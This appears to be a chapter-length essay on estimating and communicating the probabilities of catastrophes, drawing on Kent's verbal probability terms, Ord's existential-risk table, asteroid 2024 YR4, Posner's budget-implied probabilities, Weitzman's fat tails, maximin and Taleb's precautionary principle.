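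A probability might not have saved many people. A cluster of small shocks can raise the chance of a large earthquake over the next few days a hundredfold or more, but it seldom exceeds a few per cent and is often much lower. In *Are Short-Term Evacuations Warranted?* (2010), Thomas van Stiphout, Stefan Wiemer and Warner Marzocchi concluded that the evidence before the earthquake would not have justified evacuating the whole city. Many residents might have treated a figure such as one in 1,000 as zero, like the people in McClelland's experiment who bid nothing for insurance.

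But spending a night in the car is a much smaller precaution than evacuating a city. Suppose officials had announced a one-in-1,000 chance of a destructive earthquake that week, a hundred times the usual level. A family in a modern house might have stayed in bed, while one in a crumbling stone house might have followed the old custom and gone outside. Officials instead announced "no danger", which took away such a family's reason to go outside. Comparing the risk with its usual level may also help, as comparisons did in the chemical-plant experiment.

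### What readers make of the words

The IPCC uses a version of Kent's table. "Very likely" means a chance of at least 90 per cent, "likely" at least 66, "unlikely" at most 33 and "very unlikely" at most 10. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave American volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each writer had in mind. People typically put "very likely" well below 90 per cent and "very unlikely" well above 10, and many did so even with the IPCC's definitions in front of them.

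If people read such words this way, they will worry too little about a disaster described as "very likely" and too much about one described as "very unlikely". Most estimates of the probability of global catastrophe are low, so this is a point in favour of the critics of numbers. A reader told that the end of civilisation is "very unlikely" may imagine a higher risk than the writer meant.

Budescu and his colleagues also found that readers' beliefs about climate change affected the probabilities they gave. Sceptics can read a vague word as a lower chance than worried readers do, so both can keep the opinions they started with. The researchers suggested printing the numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), which they wrote with Michael Smithson, reports a test of this format on more than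 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers who saw both words and numbers gave answers closer to the panel's meaning and distinguished better between the phrases.

Two phrases can also lead people to different decisions even when people translate them into the same percentage. *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999), by the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, reports an experiment in which students read about a medical treatment. Some read that there was "some possibility" it would help, and others that it was "quite uncertain" it would help. Students took both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 30 per cent. Yet about nine in ten of those who read "some possibility" recommended the treatment, compared with only about a third of those who read "quite uncertain". The share among students who saw a percentage fell in between.

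An engineer who puts the chance of the dam failing at 30 per cent can reassure or alarm the council without lying. The council will think about the dam breaking if she writes that there is "some possibility" of a failure, and about the dam holding if she writes that a failure is "quite uncertain". Unless the council asks her for the figure, it won't know that she has done this.

### Numbers in the hands of decision makers

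Intelligence officers have long resisted giving percentages, partly because they feared politicians would mistake them for science and act rashly. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this concern in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). They gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions about risky operations, stating the chances in words for some and in percentages for others. Those who read percentages were less willing to support the risky action and more inclined to gather more information first.

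That is the opposite of what the officers feared, and it suggests that an explicit figure might have made Kennedy more cautious about the Bay of Pigs. Whether a figure would make people more careful about other catastrophes depends on which option they see as the gamble. A manager deciding whether to launch a Shuttle would probably hesitate. But a government considering a drastic precaution, such as spraying aerosols to cool the planet, might also hesitate, because the precaution is risky too.

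Friedman and colleagues also reported a second result, which favours words. When the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, those who used numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, and the effect was greatest among the people with the worst judgement. Percentages therefore seem to make readers more careful, but they seem to make some of the people who write the estimates less careful. Friedman and colleagues think training could correct this. Checking estimates against outcomes could also help, but this can't be done if the estimates are expressed in vague words.

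In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to send troops to a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. His advisers' estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent. Obama later told the journalist Mark Bowden, for the book *The Finish* (2012), that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" instead of more useful information. He told his advisers that the chances were about fifty-fifty, and he ordered the raid.

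The president was right that nobody could justify the difference between, say, 60 and 65 per cent. But "fifty-fifty" is a probability too, and it may have been too low. If four advisers said 95, 80, 60 and 40 per cent and he trusted them equally, the average would be about 69 per cent. The higher figure would not have changed his decision, though, because he evidently thought the raid was worth its dangers even at 50 per cent.

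The figures also showed Obama that his advisers disagreed, and he asked why. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, explained that they had all seen the same evidence, but those who had spent recent years successfully hunting terrorists trusted it, while those who remembered the agency's false claims about Iraqi weapons did not. The analysts who wrote about Yugoslavia in 1951 had disagreed just as widely, but they had all agreed on the phrase "serious possibility", so nobody knew until Kent asked them for numbers.

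## Why do people who divide effort among risks ask for probabilities?

Someone dividing a budget among many dangers is in a harder position than President Obama was, because money spent on one danger is no longer available for the others. Obama had a single raid to decide on, and he would have ordered it whether the chance of finding bin Laden was 50 per cent or 69. A foundation, like the council choosing between its dam and its chemical works, gets little help from advisers who call every danger a "serious risk". This is the main reason some philosophers and risk analysts estimate probabilities for disasters that have never happened.

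### Ord's estimates by cause

The best-known set of such probabilities is a table in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). It gives his degree of belief that each risk will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Cause | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (roughly, AI that does not share human values) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
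| Human-made risks that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

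If the causes were independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe would be about 18 per cent, which is fairly close to his total of one in six.

Ord warned readers not to take the figures as completely objective or precise. He wanted them to show the right order of magnitude, and thought each could easily be three times too high or too low. With errors that large, the true figure could be one in 30 for AI and one in 10 for engineered pandemics, so the table doesn't show which is the greater danger. But even if Ord's figure were three times too low for nuclear war and three times too high for AI, AI would still be about ten times as likely to end civilisation for good.

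Other people's figures differ from Ord's by far more than a factor of three. Aird (2020) collected dozens of them in a database. James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, put the risk from AI at 0.05 per cent, 200 times lower than Ord's figure, though he said nobody should take his estimates very seriously. In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave a figure for nuclear war 20 times lower than Ord's and one for supervolcanoes about 300 times lower. Their figure for asteroids, 0.00013 per cent, almost matches his, probably because astronomers have found most of the largest nearby asteroids. Agreement between estimates of the other risks is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the people who made them had seen each other's numbers.

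In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He found the changes mixed for pandemics and AI. Scientists had developed Covid vaccines within a year, for instance, but governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

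He gave no new figures, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had moved that far. This fits his caveat, but it means the risk of nuclear catastrophe could double without changing the table. Someone who followed only the published number might be falsely reassured.

Ord also distinguished two reasons why the estimate of climate risk fell. People cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and scientists found that extreme warming was less likely than they had feared. The difference matters to donors because only the first is evidence that effort reduces risk.

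### What people use the numbers for

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish three uses for a probability that require different levels of accuracy. An insurer, or a government comparing the costs and benefits of a precaution, needs to know how likely the disaster is. Someone setting priorities may need to know only that one disaster is more likely than another. People from different organisations who want to work together may need even less. If they all agree that a risk is at least one in 1,000, they can start reducing it while they argue about the rest.

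A range can serve these purposes better than a single figure, but readers often mishandle ranges. One study put the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at between 0.001 and 7 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. Rowe and Beard fear that policymakers will conclude nobody knows anything and ignore the risk, but they think the high upper end is a reason to pay attention. At 7 per cent a year, the chance of such a war within ten years would be slightly over 50 per cent.

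Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) argue in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that people must quantify risks to set priorities among them, or to weigh a technology that reduces one risk but increases another. They reviewed 67 published claims about such risks and the methods behind them. About 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model or data. They rated ten methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness, and each scored low on at least one of these. Individual opinions were the easiest to produce and among the least trustworthy.

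Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied that better methods generally require more resources, so analysts should first ask whether anyone needs the number. In his GCRI summary, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he points out that an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He adds that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from its final figure. For example, the Reactor Safety Study's list of likely accidents proved more useful than its overall probability.

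But when money is short, few actions have no downside, because funding one project leaves less for others. Baum's argument is strongest for cheap precautions. It is weakest for people who have to divide a fixed budget among many dangers, and they are the people who most want probabilities.

Baum also explains what a figure like Ord's one in 1,000 for nuclear war contains. It is the product of two probabilities:

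$$P(\text{existential catastrophe}) = P(\text{war}) \times P(\text{existential catastrophe} \mid \text{war}).$$

If the chance of a nuclear war were one in 10, and the chance that such a war would permanently ruin humanity's prospects were one in 100, the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war would be one in 1,000. Ord chose a low figure partly because he knew of no established way that a war fought with today's arsenals would cause extinction. A reader who takes "nuclear war, 1 in 1,000" for the chance of a war will be badly misled, because a war that killed hundreds of millions of people might not count as an existential catastrophe.

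Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reply to Baum in *Existential Risk Assessment*. They accept that rigorous methods tend to be harder to use, but maintain that researchers could easily improve both rigour and ease of use. Their earlier review suggests how. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how sure they are, and writing down the reasons for an estimate takes very little effort, yet hardly anyone who published an estimate had done either.

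### What the next dollar buys

Knowing which disaster is more likely isn't enough to decide where to spend money, because a large risk may be hard to reduce and a small one easy. Suppose a government is considering two programmes that address equally bad disasters. The first costs $1 billion and cuts one risk from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. The second costs $100 million and cuts the other from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent.

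| | First programme | Second programme |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before | 10% | 0.1% |
| Reduction | 0.1 points | 0.05 points |
| Cost | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Reduction per $1 billion | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |

Each dollar spent on the first programme buys only a fifth as much safety as a dollar spent on the second, even though the first addresses a risk a hundred times as large. What counts is the change in expected loss per dollar,

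$$\frac{(p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}) \times L}{\text{cost}},$$

where L is the size of the loss.

The size of the original risk still matters because it limits how much risk a programme can remove. The second programme can remove only 0.05 points, so the government can't spend the whole billion at that rate. If it can scale the first programme down in proportion, its best plan is to spend $100 million on the second and $900 million on the first. That removes 0.14 points of risk, compared with 0.1 if it spends everything on the larger risk.

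The answer also depends on how accurate the estimates are. Suppose the first programme removes a hundredth of the larger risk, whatever its size, and the second removes half of the smaller one. If the larger risk is three times as high as the government thinks and the smaller is a third as high, the first programme removes 0.3 points of risk per billion dollars and the second about 0.17, so the first is now better. Ord considers errors of this size easy to make, and here they would send the money to the wrong programme. If the second programme had initially looked twenty times better instead of five, the same errors would not have changed the order.

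A small risk can deserve money if work on it is cheap. Asteroids are near the bottom of Ord's table, but the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill estimated in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that early detection work in the 1980s and 1990s cost about 14 cents for each life it could be expected to save. The figure is so low because it counts the lives of future generations, so people who give those lives less weight will get a higher one.

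A list of risks by cause can also understate the benefit of reducing one of them, since one danger may make others worse. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord guessed that total existential risk would be between 0.1 and 1 percentage points lower if climate change somehow stopped being an issue. The reduction could be ten times the 0.1 per cent listed for climate change in his table, because countries would quarrel less and could put their effort into reducing other dangers.

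Precautions can also increase risk. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, warns that the field could recommend responses that do more harm than good, and says that the field's use of expected values to make decisions under uncertainty is hard to justify. If a programme reduces one risk by 0.1 points and raises another by 0.2, a calculation that includes only the first effect will make a harmful programme look beneficial. Leaving out the numbers wouldn't reveal the omission, but an analyst who includes them at least has to list the effects she counted.

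### An asteroid with a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024 and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten civilisation. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, had agreed to issue a notice whenever an asteroid wider than about 10 metres had more than a 1 per cent chance of impact. It issued one on 29 January 2025.

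NASA's estimate of the chance of impact kept rising until it peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February. For a short time, this was the most dangerous asteroid discovered in 20 years, according to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. Observatories around the world tracked it, and astronomers obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope to measure its size. Within a week of the peak, new observations had lowered NASA's estimate to a few thousandths of a per cent.

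The chance rose and fell sharply because the measurements improved, not because the astronomers had blundered. They knew only that the asteroid would be somewhere along a narrow strip of space on the day. The chance of an impact was roughly the share of the strip that the Earth covered. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 1 per cent of a strip 1.27 million kilometres long. If better measurements shorten the strip to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the share rises to 3 per cent. Once the Earth lies outside the shrinking strip, the chance drops almost to zero. If an asteroid were really going to hit, the chance would rise in the same way at first, but would then continue towards 100 per cent.

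When the asteroid moved out of view in the spring of 2025, there was still about a 4 per cent chance that it would hit the Moon instead, which could have damaged satellites and endangered astronauts. Most people expected the next observations in 2028, but a team worked out that the Webb telescope might glimpse the asteroid twice in February 2026, and it did. NASA (2026) then ruled out a lunar impact, which it had previously given a 4.3 per cent chance. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, by Narrett, Pravec and Thomas, reports that the new observations made the prediction more than 30 times as precise. The asteroid is now expected to pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800, and would have to miss that path by about 26 times the margin of error to hit the Moon. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations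 Show* (2026) adds that the team also excluded any collision with the Earth in the next hundred years.

The astronomers began a response they had planned beforehand once the chance of impact reached 1 per cent. The 97 per cent chance that the asteroid would miss the Earth did not reassure them, contrary to what Dupuy's argument would suggest. But this is a fairly easy test of his argument, since the response consisted mostly of observing with telescopes, which astronomers do anyway. The decision would have been much harder if the chance of impact had still been 3 per cent when the asteroid faded from view. Governments would then have had to choose between starting an expensive mission to deflect it and waiting until 2028, when they would have had only four years left before the possible impact.

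### Why orbits are different

Astronomers could refine the odds so quickly because they know the law that governs the asteroid's motion. Nearly all of their uncertainty came from measuring its position, and every new observation reduced it. NASA's latest update reflects better knowledge of the asteroid's path, not a change in it. Astronomers also constantly check this method against thousands of other asteroids, so they would notice if it were unreliable.

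Near misses also help them. A circle centred on the Earth and ten times as wide as the planet covers about a hundred times the area, so asteroids pass through it roughly a hundred times as often as they strike. Beard and colleagues describe how near misses can correct a short record. If an asteroid of some size has a 0.004 probability of striking each year, a century of records has about a 67 per cent chance of containing no strikes, and an analyst who counted only impacts might conclude that there was no danger. Counting the close passes would give her a much better estimate.

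Nobody has an equation like this for a civilisation-ending pandemic. Beard and colleagues cite two analyses of the risk that influenza research could accidentally start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection escapes and spreads. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million because the analysts interpreted the same kind of historical evidence differently. More observations may not bring such estimates closer together, since researchers disagree about which past events are relevant and safety standards change in the meantime.

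An asteroid also doesn't respond to forecasts, whereas people may act on an estimate of pandemic risk and reduce the risk, which would make the estimate too high. Beard and colleagues therefore assume that people will keep working against each risk about as hard as they did when the estimate was made. This makes the figures easier to compare, but anyone who quotes one should also state the assumption, because quoting the figure may lead people to change their efforts.

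### What can go wrong with explicit probabilities

Some of the most useful criticism of probability estimates comes from people who support using them. Michael Aird, who built the database of estimates, examines the problems in *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities* (MichaelA, 2020). Working out a figure can take more time than a general discussion, and the figure may leave out things the estimator knows but can't quantify. The estimator may also become overconfident and underestimate the value of looking for more evidence. Readers may cling to the first number they hear, and a number that looks foolish may damage the estimator's reputation.

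Aird concluded that some of these problems are real, but that others, including overconfidence, might be worse without numbers. His view on overconfidence is hard to reconcile with Friedman's experiment, in which security professionals who gave their estimates as numbers were more overconfident than those who used words. His view about readers is better supported. His database records that the AI researcher Paul Christiano called his own estimate of 10 per cent "kind of a random number" and said that he would give different numbers if asked again. Readers who see only the estimate in a table would not know he had said this.

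Another item on Aird's list, the optimiser's curse, particularly affects people who divide money among risks. Suppose ten programmes each remove one unit of risk per million dollars. An analyst estimates each one separately, and her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a unit. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten will average about 1.8 units, so if she picks that programme, it will usually remove less risk than she estimated. If she knows less about some programmes, those will tend to rank highest, because their estimates vary more.

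A funder can correct for this by moving every uncertain estimate towards the average for similar programmes, and moving the least certain ones furthest. People who choose without numbers are also likely to have overrated the cause that impresses them most, but they have no estimates to adjust.

### How an assumption became an estimate

A number can also outlive the purpose it was made for. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government, and had to decide how much weight to give the welfare of future people. He thought the only good reason to give them less weight than people alive now was that they might never exist. He therefore assumed a 0.1 per cent chance each year that humanity would die out, which gives welfare a century from now a weight of

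$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

The American economist William Nordhaus discounted future welfare by 1.5 per cent a year, which gives welfare a century from now a weight of about 0.22. Stern's low rate made climate damage in the distant future count for much more. If Stern had assumed a higher chance of extinction, his case for cutting emissions would have been weaker, because fewer future people would be expected to benefit.

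The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman describes what happened next in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). A report by the Global Priorities Project stated that Stern's review had "suggested" a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of human extinction. In a prominent quotation, the report called the figure an estimate and claimed that, if correct, it meant the average person was over five times as likely to die in a human extinction event as in a road accident. *The Atlantic* built an article around the comparison. After a blogger pointed out that Stern had never meant the figure as an estimate, the project published a correction and the magazine changed its text, but the magazine's correction gave the chance as .01, which is ten times too high.

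Rowe and Beard warned of this sort of mistake, noting that people easily misapply figures produced for setting a discount rate. Aird left Stern's figure out of his database for the same reason. The mistake made the danger of extinction look better established than it was, so the number caused false alarm rather than false reassurance. If Stern's model had needed a smaller figure, the same mistake could just as easily have caused false reassurance.

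Sandman doubts that a sound number would have moved many readers either. In his view, people struggle to keep in mind that something is both terrible and unlikely, so they focus on one and forget the other. They may also treat "extremely unlikely" as "impossible", or feel that extinction isn't their responsibility and that nothing they do would help. His evidence comes largely from experience with other risks, but it suggests that numbers may be more useful to officials who compare risks for a living than to the public.

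### When the worst case swamps everything else

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman proved that under certain assumptions the most extreme outcomes add so much to the expected loss that it has no limit.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer you are. On one common formula, being reduced to a tenth of today's living standard does about 10 units of harm, being reduced to a hundredth does about 100, and so on. Now suppose that the first of these has a chance of one in 1,000, and that each further tenfold fall is a tenth as likely as the one before. The expected harm is

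$$\frac{10}{1{,}000} + \frac{100}{10{,}000} + \frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000} + \dots = 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + \dots,$$

which grows for ever. If each further fall were a hundredth as likely instead, the terms would shrink quickly and the total would be only about 0.011.

The result therefore depends on how fast the probabilities fall among outcomes that nobody has observed. Weitzman argued that scientists can't learn this from the limited evidence about the climate, and that estimates should allow for a fat tail. An analyst who considers only the likely range of warming may leave out most of the expected loss, and her figure will then be falsely reassuring. Weitzman accepted that the calculation needs some upper limit on the loss, and he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. But the answer then depends heavily on which limit the analyst picks.

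Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail of the probability distribution is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as living standards approach zero. The second condition implies that people would give up almost everything to remove any chance of total ruin, however small. They don't behave that way, since they spend little on protection from asteroids.

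The economist Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that a fat tail no longer automatically justifies more spending than a thin one once the analyst limits how much an extra dollar can be worth to someone who has almost nothing. He thought strict climate policy could be justified even with a thin tail, depending on the costs and the likely damage.

These replies remove the infinity, but they leave much of Weitzman's practical worry unanswered. A large finite loss can still dominate the calculation, and nobody can measure its probability. The same arithmetic also gives high priority to poorly supported stories with enormous stakes. If someone claims that a new technology has "just a 1 per cent chance" of destroying humanity's future, the calculation will rank her cause above almost everything else, even if she has no evidence for the 1 per cent.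 A funder can reasonably ask her for evidence before multiplying by the stakes.

Pindyck also pointed out that climate change isn't the only possible catastrophe. He and Ian Martin developed this point in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), which shows that a society should not necessarily prevent every disaster that seems worth preventing when considered alone. Suppose a country faces ten such disasters, and preventing each would cost 12 per cent of its national income. Each project might pass a cost-benefit test on its own, but all ten would cost 120 per cent of that income. To choose well which ones to leave out, the country would need to compare how likely the disasters are.

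## Can a decision be made without a single probability?

A country that can't afford to prevent every disaster has to compare how likely they are, but someone considering one precaution may need to know much less. It may be enough to know that the danger is more likely than some threshold, or that one plan works tolerably well whatever happens. Several decision methods use this fact to work without estimating a single probability, though most still need a judgement about probability at another step.

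### The break-even probability

A precaution that costs C and would wholly prevent a loss L is worth buying if the probability of the loss exceeds C/L, the break-even probability. For a precaution that costs $1 billion and prevents a loss of $1 trillion, this is 0.1 per cent. Two experts who put the probability at 1 per cent and 50 per cent should therefore both buy the precaution, despite their disagreement.

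The comparison also makes a low figure less reassuring. A minister who hears "1 per cent" may relax, but she would find that harder if her adviser added that a 0.1 per cent chance would be enough to justify the expense.

Few precautions work completely. If this one removes only a share r of the danger, the break-even probability becomes

$$p^{*} = \frac{C}{rL}.$$

At r = 10 per cent the threshold rises to 1 per cent, and the more optimistic expert no longer has a reason to buy. Someone therefore has to estimate how well the precaution works, which is itself a judgement about probabilities. Someone also has to put a price on the loss, and experts who disagree about the price will get different thresholds.

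Aryeh Englander, who was writing a doctoral thesis on estimating the risk from AI, turned the idea into a procedure in *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*. He first asks at which probabilities the decision would change, and then collects estimates. If the decision would change only below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, and every plausible estimate lies between the two, more analysis would waste money.

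In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers a cybersecurity rule that would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The government should adopt the rule even though nobody can say which part of that range is more likely, because even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost. But if the costs and benefits of a technology could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, this comparison gives no answer.

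It also gives no answer when the threshold falls between the experts' estimates, as it did with the collider at Brookhaven. In his review *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), the policy scholar Edward Parson describes a calculation by Richard Posner, an American judge and legal economist. Ignoring the risk to the Earth, Posner valued ten years of experiments at $400 million more than they cost. He priced the end of the world at $600 trillion. At his discount rate of 3 per cent, the experiments were worth doing if the yearly chance of disaster was below about one in 13 million. Two teams of physicists had put the upper bound on that chance at one in 500 million and one in 500,000 a year. Only the first bound was low enough to justify the experiments.

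### What a budget implies

In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner also worked backwards from spending to probability. He divided a government's yearly spending on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, and treated the result as the yearly probability that the government was implicitly assuming. If that probability was far below scientists' estimates, he concluded that the government should spend more.

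At the time, the United States spent about $4 million a year on finding dangerous asteroids. Posner supposed that an asteroid two kilometres wide would kill 1.5 billion people, and he valued each life at $2 million, for a loss of $3 quadrillion. The implied probability is

$$\frac{\$4 \times 10^{6}}{\$3 \times 10^{15}} \approx \frac{1}{750{,}000{,}000}.$$

Scientists put the chance of such an impact at one in 250,000 a year, about 3,000 times as high. Posner applied the same method to terrorism. Reason, an American magazine, reports that he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, while the federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent one. That spending implies that the chance of such a plague is one in 500,000 a year.

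The method is useful because it reveals a probability that nobody has had to defend. An official who says the risk of an attack is unknowable has still chosen a budget, and Posner can ask her whether she thinks the chance is as low as that budget implies.

But the answer depends heavily on the dollar value given to a life. For an asteroid ten kilometres wide, which would kill everyone, Posner cut that value to $50,000, arguing that people care less about very small probabilities. This put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a fifth of the cost he assigned to the deaths of 1.5 billion people. The budget then implied a probability not far from scientists' estimates of one in 50 million to one in 100 million, so it looked about right. At $2 million a life, the implied probability falls to one in six billion, and the budget looks far too small. Parson found none of the arguments for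 the lower value persuasive.

Parson's main objection is that a small budget may have nothing to do with a low estimate of the risk. If no available measure could stop a disaster, the right amount to spend is zero, however likely the disaster is. If a cheap measure could stop it completely, the right amount is the price of that measure. What matters is how much the next dollar reduces the risk, as it does for anyone dividing money among several dangers. Parson shows that if the probability falls with spending E according to

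$$P(E) = kE^{-a},$$

then the best budget satisfies E/L = aP. Posner's ratio equals the true probability only when a is 1, which means that doubling the budget halves the risk. If a is 0.1, doubling the budget cuts the risk by only 7 per cent. A government that spent exactly the right amount would then appear to be assuming a tenth of the true probability.

The same caution applies to running the calculation forwards. Insurance Journal (2017) multiplied Posner's $3 quadrillion by one in 250,000 and got an expected loss of $12 billion a year. This is the most anyone should pay to remove the whole risk from such asteroids, not the amount governments should spend on telescopes.

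Posner was more convincing when he considered particular measures. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), he assumed that a tsunami like the 2004 Indian Ocean one happens once a century and kills 250,000 people, an average of 2,500 a year. He thought that at that rate sirens and public education would be well worth their cost, but moving people away from the coast mostly would not. He still needed a probability, but a rough one was enough.

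### Choosing the least bad worst case

The precautionary principle requires less information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that its basic idea is "better safe than sorry", and that much of its appeal comes from cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm and acted too late. Dupuy complained that the principle rests on a misunderstanding of why people fail to act. Decision theorists object instead that "better safe than sorry" doesn't specify which option is safe.

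People can decide without a probability by using the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, gives an example. With option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. With option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you choose B, and most people would agree if they knew nothing about the odds. But some would choose A if they knew that it paid $100 in all but one case in ten million and that B nearly always ended in a slap.

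Following the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner therefore limits the rule to situations where people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and the risk includes an outcome they could hardly accept. He thinks climate change meets these conditions, partly because the world economy could bear the cost of stabilising emissions.

Sunstein replies that when people care little about the gains, the advice is close to trivial, since anyone would pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Real precautions cost much more. He argues that a country that followed maximin on climate change would cut emissions so fast that energy prices would soar and many people would become poor. A society might also face twenty potentially catastrophic dangers of unknown probability, along with twenty less severe but still terrible ones, some of them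 90 per cent likely. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on the first group and have nothing left for the second.

Many economists also object that maximin makes sense only for someone with an unlimited fear of risk. Sunstein thinks this objection fails when nobody knows anything about the probabilities, because it assumes people know that the worst case is unlikely. He accepts the objection when they do know this. For example, if they know the chance of disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, maximin still requires them to avoid it, whatever they must give up.

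Maximin requires a judgement about probability because someone has to decide which possible outcomes to consider. Almost any option could end in disaster if far-fetched scenarios count. Gardiner says that people should count only "realistic" threats, but as Sunstein points out, dismissing a threat as unrealistic means judging that its probability is very low. People who use maximin make this judgement once, when they list the possible outcomes. After that, a threat that only just qualified has as much influence as one that is almost certain.

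### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, Read and colleagues argue that the principle should apply only when harm could spread through a whole system and destroy it for good. They call this ruin. Where ruin is possible, those who propose an action would have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. For all other dangers, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

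Taleb and colleagues argue that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable", partly because the chance of ruin grows when such risks are repeated. A one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but whoever accepts it once has the same reason to accept it again. After 10,000 such risks, the chance of ruin is about 63 per cent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 per cent.

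This is a good argument against a habit of taking such risks, but it doesn't show that any single risk is unacceptable. It also assumes that the risks don't shrink. If each were half as large as the one before, starting at one in 10,000, the total risk could never exceed one in 5,000.

Their other argument is that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Weitzman's sum had no limit either, but he drew a more modest conclusion. However, every option has some chance of ending in ruin. Genetically modified crops might conceivably destroy the world's ecosystems, but a ban on them might leave farmers helpless against a new plant disease, and the resulting famine might lead to a nuclear war. If any chance above zero counts, both options have an infinite expected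 loss, so comparing expected losses can't show which is better.

Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero. They write that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, since otherwise people would not be here. But Tegmark and Bostrom criticised the same reasoning in the collider reports. The risks may well be practically zero, but that is a judgement about probability, and it has to be made before the principle can be applied.

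"The Precautionary Principle", a paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, describes its method as using probability theory "without computing probabilities". Its test is whether harm could spread. The paper accepts small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would do limited and well-studied damage, but calls for severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and which farmers grow over vast areas. Cass Sunstein thinks the fears about such crops now look badly out of date, and notes that a ban could deprive very poor people of cheap and nutritious food. A gene can also spread without doing harm, so applying the test to these crops still requires asking how likely the gene is to do damage once it has spread.

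Taleb and colleagues argue more convincingly that people should want more precaution if climate models are unreliable, though those who distrust the models often want to wait. The less reliable the models are, the more probability we should give to extreme outcomes, including bad ones. For a doubling of greenhouse gases, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5°C gave about a 2 per cent chance of warming above 6°C. If the models were reliable enough to cut the standard deviation to 1°C, that chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent. A sceptic who thinks the models exaggerate warming can still reasonably ask for less precaution.

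### Precautions with risks of their own

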